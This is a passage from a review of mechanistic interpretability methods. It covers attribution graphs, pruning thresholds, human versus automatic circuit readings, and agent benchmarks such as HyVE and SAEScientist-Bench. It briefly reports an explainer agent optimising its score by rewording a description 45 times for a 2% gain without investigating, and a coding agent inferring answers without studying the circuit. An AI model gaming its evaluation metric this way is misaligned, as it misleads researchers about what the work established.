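Other automatic measures also need checking before they replace a human reference. A common way to score a circuit is to replace the signals outside it and see whether the model still gives the same output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, 2026) compared pairs of circuits found by four automatic methods. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well got the better score. These errors were partly due to the replaced signals. Restoring selected signals from the intact model removed 96 of 100 selected errors.

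### Circuits built from known programs

Another solution is to use circuits whose workings are known in advance. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, which cites the March study as concurrent work, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 such circuits, with 163 components in total. Each circuit began as a short program that software turned into a small transformer. Further training made the transformer's weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues left out two versions of the indirect-object task because a model might remember the answer.

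One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a", it returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results.

The HyVE agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It observes a component, proposes a role and tests it with an intervention. If the test contradicts the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. In the "x" circuit, it found that the first MLP's output was very different for "x" than for other letters, and proposed that the MLP was an "x" detector. It then replaced the MLP's output for "x" with its output for another letter, and did the reverse. The model's answer changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

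Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. The table's first four columns cover the whole benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two give human ratings of 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Role category | Description | Task | Code ran | Hypothesis fits observation | Test fits hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
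| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The five role categories are easier to guess than they look, because 72 of the 120 MLPs belong to one category and 32 of the 43 attention heads belong to another. Always choosing the most common category for each kind of component would give the right answer for 104 of 163 components, or 64%, without running an experiment. Qwen's 67% is barely better. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them.

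### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

Khan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models are good at forming hypotheses and worse at validating them. For example, HyVE correctly described the attention head in the "x" circuit as calculating a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the "x" positions. The head attends equally to every position so far and averages the "x" signals. In one test plan, the agent proposed removing the head's contribution and checking whether the fractions went wrong. They would go wrong under either account, so the test could show that the head mattered but not how it worked. Suppressing a "Texas" supernode likewise can show that it matters but not how it works.

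A good plan can also fail because the code doesn't run. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only about half of its code ran without errors, so many of its hypotheses went untested.

The contrast between hypotheses and tests is less clear than the ratings of 1.94 suggest. A hypothesis got full marks if it followed from the agent's own observation, even if it was wrong, and one author rated all the hypotheses. Two people rated the test plans and agreed only modestly (κ = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They agreed much more on whether a description was correct (κ = 0.83), so it seems that people also find it hard to judge whether an experiment tests a claim.

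Removing the validation step lowered the description scores by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the score came from hypotheses that the agent had not tested. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model, so even with a reliable answer key, a correct answer doesn't show that the agent studied the circuit.

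Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out the reference roles by hand, from interventions, and deliberately included components that look important but are not. One late MLP strongly promotes the correct answer, yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. A backup head has no effect when removed alone, but matters once two stronger heads are gone. HyVE with Claude first labeled this head a main route, then correctly relabeled it a backup after the test failed.

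Claude described eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini, which gave the best descriptions for the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a component's apparent support for the answer as proof that the model depended on it. Analysts who label transcoder features from their logit effects can make the same mistake.

### Human explanations of features

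We can't infer from the results for attention heads how accurate an agent would be on an attribution graph, because heads are few and often do several jobs, while a graph contains hundreds of features that each do something narrower. The problem with using human explanations as a reference also applies to features, and two studies of SAE features show it in opposite ways.

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared explanations of 27 Gemma-2-2B features. EleutherAI's standard pipeline, which writes a description in one pass, averaged 83.8% on three automatic scores. An agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model averaged 81.6%. Human experts with the full Neuronpedia toolkit averaged 67.6% and had the best explanation for only one feature.

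The experts may have understood the features as well as the pipeline did, even though their explanations scored lower. For one feature, the pipeline's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. A human added that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For another feature, the human explained which kind of word it predicts and scored 55%, while the pipeline's description of the input text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model is poor at applying careful descriptions with several conditions. They also see weak evidence that some features have no tidy explanation.

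Their agent also adapted to the scoring. It rarely used steering, which did not improve the scores, and in one run it reworded a description 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) instead used as the standard a single feature that human experts had selected for each of 20 concepts. They gave ten newer agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the best match among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The best agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to a concept and not to similar text (92.9 points against 98.9), but did much worse at finding features that steer the model toward the concept (31.5 against 57.8). As in HyVE, some errors came from misreading results. One agent tested its Portuguese candidate on matching sentences in Portuguese and English, found that it responded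 more strongly to the English ones, and still submitted it.

Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, submitted a different feature from the one the experts chose. Its feature separated Portuguese from other text perfectly and steered the model into Portuguese slightly better than the experts' feature did, with 88.8 points against 85.0. But it activated much more weakly, and part of the score depends on how a feature's activation ranks against that of the experts' feature. It received 4 of 200 possible points on that part, which lowered its overall score to 64, compared with 95 for the experts' feature.

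## How much of a circuit comes from the analyst

Researchers could more easily interpret a disagreement between a human and a machine explanation if they knew how much two careful people would disagree about the same graph. None of the studies described so far measured this. But the published methods record many of the choices on which two people could differ, and the analyst makes the first of these before the software computes anything.

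### Choosing the prompt and the output

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so the choice of prompt limits which mechanisms it can show. Ameisen and colleagues picked case studies where attention patterns are not the interesting part of the computation, and they also found many prompts where the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless". The published circuits are therefore a favorable sample of what the method produces.

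One of the less successful prompts is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and their interventions suggest that these features play a crucial role. For simplicity, their description of the graph also leaves out two other paths to the answer.

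The analyst also chooses how to word the prompt. The addition prompts begin with "calc:" because the 18-layer research model adds much better with that prefix. This is a sensible way to get a clear circuit, though the model might add differently in an ordinary sentence.

Birardi and Paulo measured how much the features in a graph overlap from prompt to prompt, dividing the number of features that two graphs share by the number that appear in either. For US capitals, the overlap averaged 0.47, with 0.54 in early layers and 0.29 in late ones. These figures probably reflect differences between states, so the effect of wording alone remains unclear. Birardi and Paulo describe the comparison as one between different wordings of the same question, but they compared 1,225 pairs, which is exactly the number of ways to pair 50 states.

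Someone also has to decide which output the graph should explain. For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues traced back from "DAG" alone. The circuit-tracer library includes up to ten candidate tokens, and ADAG traces the combined score of the top five. This choice affects which features look important. For example, a feature that raises the scores of all state capitals equally would stand out in a graph traced from the score of "Austin". Its direct effect would vanish in a graph traced from the difference between the "Austin" and "Sacramento" scores, because it raises both by the same amount.

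Standard graphs also show only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the analyst has to suspect that these inactive features matter and add them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin".

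### Changing the pruning threshold

The pruning threshold determines how much of an attribution graph the analyst sees. Ameisen and colleagues give four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from the loosest of the four settings to the strictest removes 89% of the nodes and lowers the completeness score by a third. Any of the four would be defensible. An analyst could read all 27 nodes of the smallest graph with some care, but would have to skip most of the largest one. A minor path could go unreported either way, because it is missing from the smallest graph or because the analyst never looks at it in the largest.

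To find out which edges depend on the setting, Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned each graph in several ways and counted how often each edge survived:

stability of an edge = settings that keep it / all settings tried

Edges that appear under every setting form the core. Parekh calls an edge "contingent" if it appears under at least half of the settings but not all, and "noise" if it appears under fewer than half. With nine settings, an edge that appears in six graphs has a stability of 0.67, so it is contingent.

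If the analyst only tightens the thresholds, each graph contains the next, and the edges common to all of them are those of the strictest graph. Parekh therefore moved the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of the connections between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps many nodes but a smaller share of the connections.

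Parekh tried this on 50 short factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B. With nine settings, the average overlap between the edges of two pruned graphs was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two graphs of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share about half their edges, so the choice of setting matters a good deal. The core was about 40 times smaller than the combined set of surviving edges, but it retained about 81% of the full graph's total edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama.

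The core also did well in a causal test on 20 prompts. Parekh copied the core nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Copying every node that survived at least one setting gave 34.2. Stability is a weaker guide to individual edges. In a smaller analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

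An analyst could use this method to avoid basing an interpretation on an edge that disappears under a slightly different threshold. But the method varies only the pruning, so an edge can remain under all nine settings and still connect two mislabeled features.

### Leaving out the boring parts

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the labeling and grouping of features depends on judgment. They use some automatic scores to check whether features are interpretable, but say that they "still rely heavily on subjective evaluation in practice". They did not try to quantify whether the features in a supernode belong together, and leave readers to check that the groupings make sense. Readers can do this in the interactive graphs, but they have to open each feature and read its top activations, which takes far longer than reading the diagram.

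The last step is to choose which nodes to present. Ameisen and colleagues decided not to measure the sufficiency of these final subgraphs, meaning how much of the model's behavior they explain, because a good diagram often omits parts that are "boring" but necessary. In an addition circuit, for example, features that recognize a math problem have to be active, but a reader learns little from them about how the model adds 36 and 59. Leaving them out would still lower a sufficiency score.

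Leaving out boring nodes is reasonable, since an explanation that included everything would be as hard to read as the graph. But the analyst chooses the question, and also decides which nodes are boring for that question. Without a score, a reader can't tell whether the omitted nodes carry a tenth of the influence or most of it. The human-annotated Dallas circuit has scores, which show that most of the end-to-end influence runs outside the diagram.

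Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more principled rule, which is to compare similar prompts and leave out the features that are present on all of them. The analyst would have one less decision to make, but the rule could remove too much. On prompts about state capitals, it would drop the features for the word "capital", which the circuit needs.

In Birardi and Paulo's comparison of the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, 119 features appeared in both graphs with the same group name. They carried 51% of the influence in the Dallas graph and 49% in the Oakland graph. An analyst who treated shared features as background would therefore have discarded about half of the influence in each graph, though most pairs of states have less in common than these two.

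### Several readings of the Dallas prompt

Researchers have read the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B more often than any other, so it is the natural place to look for differences between readings. The table compares the human annotation on Neuronpedia with the automatic readings by Birardi and Paulo and by Patel and colleagues.

| | Human annotation | Birardi and Paulo | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
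| Prompt starts with "Fact:" | Yes | No | No |
| Transcoder | Per-layer | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
| Features before grouping | Not given | 1,182 | 42 |
| Features in groups | 21 | 458 | Not given |
| Groups | 5 | 8 | Not given |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 | Not given |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 | Not given |

Birardi and Paulo say that the human annotation covers the same prompt as theirs, but Neuronpedia lists the annotation with the prefix "Fact:" and per-layer transcoders. The two circuits therefore use different sets of features. The model may also differ, because Birardi and Paulo refer to both Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version.

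This makes the scores hard to compare. The automatic circuit has 22 times as many features as the human one and a replacement score 1.8 times as high. Adding features tends to raise the score, and using cross-layer transcoders can raise it independently of how features are grouped. On Ameisen and colleagues' test prompt, cross-layer transcoders scored 0.24 higher than per-layer transcoders, about the same as the gap between these two circuits.

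The groups differ too. Birardi and Paulo's eight are "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". Hanna and colleagues put features for capitals and features for saying a capital into one group, while probe prompting puts them in separate groups. "Say (Texas)" could also lead a reader to think that the state's name is a candidate answer, which the simple chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin doesn't suggest.

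A harder case in Patel and colleagues' smaller graph is a feature they labeled "capital (economics)" because it is active on the word "capital" in text about loans and markets. An analyst could reasonably put it in the "capital" group, for the same reason Ameisen and colleagues put the "synergy" feature with Michael Jordan, or leave it out as irrelevant to geography. Patel and colleagues' instructions for GPT-5 mini call for a third reasonable option, a separate group for senses of the word that the prompt doesn't need.

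### What agreement on Texas adds

Despite these differences, all three readings include a step for Texas. This agreement is weaker evidence than usual because everyone knew what to expect. Lindsey and colleagues had published the Texas step in March 2025, and a person who knows some geography would guess it anyway.

The automatic methods also had the advantage of information about the task. Birardi and Paulo developed probe prompting on questions about state capitals and acknowledge that they may have fitted their decisions to that setting. Their software prompts a language model for the concepts the graph should contain, then tests the features on prompts such as "A state in the United States is Texas". In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt even when labeling individual features, though it is instructed to use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity.

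The value of the agreement depends on how often the same readers would report a Texas step in a model that had none. Suppose that they would report it 95% of the time if it existed and 60% of the time if it didn't. One report would then multiply the odds in favor of the step by

0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6

and three independent reports would multiply them by about 4. If readers reported a false step only 5% of the time, a single report would multiply the odds by 19. The percentages are invented, since none of these studies measured the rate of false reports. The three readings are also not independent, so even a factor of 4 would be too generous. The better evidence for the Texas step comes from interventions, especially the swaps that made the model answer "Sacramento".

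Comparing human and automated readings is more informative when both start from the same graph. Patel and colleagues show their pipeline's groups next to the human ones for eight of the circuit-tracer library's annotated prompts. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", both readings contain a step for basketball. On the French version, the pipeline also formed a group for saying "football", which competes with the right answer. For one of the two French or Spanish prompts about which season follows spring, the pipeline has a group called "say summer" where the human annotator has a general group for seasons and times of year. On "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the pipeline separates countries, nationalities and languages, which the human annotator combined into broader groups.

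Most of these differences are in the details, and a reader would usually get a similar story from either diagram. But "say summer" implies that the model's answer is already determined at that point, while a group for seasons doesn't. The people who built the pipeline also selected these examples, which compare one person with one machine.

None of the studies described here had several people annotate the same attribution graph independently. Each of the 15 graphs in the library has one human annotation, and Arora and colleagues' comparison of descriptions used one expert. We therefore don't know how often two trained analysts would choose the same nodes, form the same groups or explain the circuit the same way. A study of this would be most useful if it used prompts whose mechanisms nobody has published, so that the analysts couldn't agree by remembering the answer.

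### Many defensible methods, different claims

The closest evidence comes from a different kind of circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion if they chose different settings. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst would have written something different.

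Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the model has to complete a sentence with the recipient's name. The software estimates how much each of the model's 32,491 internal connections contributes to the answer, mostly based on what would happen if the connection carried the signal from a different prompt. It then keeps the most important connections as the circuit. The analyst chooses, among other things, how to estimate importance, what to put in place of a removed signal, and how to measure whether the circuit still works. Mahale took every option from published software and planned to run all 18,480 valid combinations. One method of estimating importance crashed every time, which left 15,840.

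A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim, with no person or language model involved in the wording. In the main version, the claim is whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is small, medium or large. Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because no circuit met the required standard in the others.

If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the shares of combinations that lead to each claim, the chance that two combinations disagree is very nearly

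1 − (*p₁*² + *p₂*² + …)

This measure is demanding, because even if 70% of analysts made one claim and 30% made another, two analysts picked at random would disagree 42% of the time. Mahale's figure was 73.2%. The most common claim, a large circuit in the early layers, had only a 41% share. The second most common, a small circuit in the late layers, contradicts the first and had a 28% share.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of the same size, and created random circuits as a baseline.

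| Pairs compared | Claim | Found circuits disagree | Random circuits disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Layers and size | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same number of connections | Layers and size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same number of connections | Layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

At equal sizes, the found circuits are more consistent with each other than random ones are, so the method does detect something real. The first row misleadingly makes the found circuits look worse than random ones, because large random circuits all touch every part of the model and therefore lead to the same claim.

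An average disagreement rate of 27.1% is what would result if about 84% of circuits led to one claim and 16% to another. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, but among smaller circuits, the ones people can hope to understand, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed on layers and size, depending on the number of connections.

Fixing one setting for everyone would reduce disagreement only a little. The most influential setting was the measure of whether the circuit still works, and 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when it was held constant. Two circuits also tended to get different examples right, agreeing hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce (κ = 0.015), so they were not different routes to the same behavior.

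The study applies to human readings of attribution graphs only by analogy. It covers one small model and one task, and its aim is to find a circuit that works across many prompts. The edges of an attribution graph follow directly from the transcoder and the prompt, so the analyst makes fewer decisions about how to calculate them. The output of Mahale's rule also includes properties of a circuit, such as its main layers, that a human analyst might never mention.

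Human reading could make the disagreement larger or smaller. Two people could label the same nodes differently, which can't happen with Mahale's rule. They could also start from graphs that share only half their edges and both conclude that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. That agreement would be reassuring if it arose because the strongest paths appear in both graphs, but not if it arose because both people expected Texas, and their diagrams might look the same in either case.

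### Choices built into automatic methods

Automatic grouping applies the same procedure every time, but it doesn't fully remove the analyst's influence, because someone has to design the procedure and many of the analyst's choices become settings.

In ADAG, for example, Arora and colleagues chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for state capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for addition. On the capitals data, the silhouette score was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A higher score is better, but it doesn't make 64 the right number, and even with 64 groups the method merged Dallas and Texas.

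Arora and colleagues made further choices when drawing the finished ADAG diagram. They showed only the 50 strongest edges between groups and hid any group left without an edge. They also provide a complete version, so readers can check what is missing. The first diagram is easier to read because it leaves things out, as a human analyst's diagram does.

In probe prompting, the analyst's choices are built into the rules for grouping features. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot circuits, then fixed them before the main experiments. Small changes to the thresholds made little difference, but the choice of four roles matters more. Birardi and Paulo compared these roles with four groups made by a standard clustering method, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match only by chance. The index was 0.51 overall and ranged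 from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products. The rules are therefore a reasonable way to divide the features, but not the only one.

A person may also influence which concepts the method looks for. In the first version of probe prompting, Birardi describes human input as limited to vetting the list of concepts. This takes little time, but the list determines the probes, which determine what the groups can be called. If "the American South" isn't on the list, the method is unlikely to find a group for it.

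Patel and colleagues put their choices into written instructions, which makes those choices unusually easy to inspect. They tell GPT-5 mini to include a specific name in a feature's label if the name recurs in the passages, "even in a minority of them". A feature that responds to several southern states could get the label "Texas" if Texas came up more than once. Vague labels make a graph useless, but preferring specific ones favors the expected answer on the Dallas prompt.

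Under the grouping instructions, the graph should also be coherent and bring out the main meaning of the prompt. A good group should feel connected to at least one other, and groups about grammar should be removed. In the final phase, GPT-5 mini also removes groups with no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning, but keeps intermediate steps and closely related alternatives such as neighboring states. Following these instructions requires an idea of the chain of reasoning, which is what the graph is supposed to reveal. GPT-5 mini could therefore remove an unexpected mechanism because it seems unconnected to the rest.

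In the 15 graphs with human annotations, this last phase reduced the average from 250 features in 11.1 groups to 208 features in 8.3 groups. Some of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but about 43 features per graph also ended up in no group.

Automation does have an important advantage, because a pipeline can start afresh on the same graph with different settings, while a human analyst remembers the first result. A small graph costs about 5 cents to process, so a researcher could try 20 versions of the instructions for a dollar and keep the groups that recur, much as Parekh did with edges. Patel and colleagues' code already supports several versions of the guidance on how specific groups should be, though their paper prints only the default. Comparing versions would show which groups depend on the wording, but it would not correct a preference that all 20 shared. Such a preference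 would affect every graph in a search of a thousand.

### Graphs as a source of hypotheses

The main reply to these worries is that nobody has to trust the diagram, because the hypotheses it suggests can be tested. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely", and then test them in the original model. Patel and colleagues also describe circuit tracing as a tool for generating hypotheses. If an experiment confirms a hypothesis, it doesn't matter whether the analyst reached it by measurement or by guessing.

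Intervention experiments work well for testing specific predictions that could easily have failed. An analyst who expects to see Texas might draw a box with that label, but the expectation can't make a model answer "Sacramento" when the analyst swaps in California features. An experiment can also reveal a wrong label, as in Arora and colleagues' work on medical advice. They used a prompt in which a hurried user has five leftover pills and can't remember which to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers, according to a judge model. They then set the activity of each group of neurons to zero or doubled it, and sampled 50 answers each time.

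| Label of the group | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 52% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits the result, because removing a group that steers the model toward safety should lead to more harmful answers, and it did. Removing "medication safety deflection" should also have led to more harmful answers, but they stopped. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have led to fewer, but they doubled. Anyone who relied on these two labels to make the model safer would have removed the wrong group.

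Testing an explanation improves it only if someone revises it afterward. In this case, the labels stayed in the table even though the experiment had exposed the problem. Arora and colleagues discuss the group called "urgent medication reminders" under another name, "medical pronouns", and suggest that it actually helps the model follow instructions in general.

Steering the model to test a reading gives weaker support for that reading when others pass the same test. On the Dallas prompt, the human groups and the much larger automatic groups redirected the model to "Austin" about equally often. This supports both sets of features but doesn't help in choosing between two quite different diagrams. The analyst also makes choices in the experiment, such as how strongly to steer and which layers to edit, so testing still depends on judgment.

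An experiment can only test a hypothesis that someone has proposed. If the analyst never opens a node, or removes it as uninteresting, their predictions won't include it, and a successful test of the remaining path provides little evidence about it. For example, the graph for the multiple-choice question contained a testable path from the feature for tokens following "(b)" to the answer "B". An intervention could have confirmed that path without showing how the model arrived at the date the war ended.

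Many readings are never tested. Patel and colleagues suggested that Gemma-2-2B was planning ahead when river features appeared before "Fork", but did not intervene on those features. They present the example as a proof of concept, and it is a reasonable hypothesis, but the diagram looks the same as one backed by many experiments.

When two readings compete, the most useful experiment is one where they predict different results. An analyst who thinks the model first recognizes Dallas and then infers Texas could suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original activations. "Austin" should then lose only the support that comes directly from the Dallas features. If its probability fell much further than that, the Texas features would not have the role shown in the diagram. An analyst who had put Dallas and Texas in one group would have to split the group to run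 this test.
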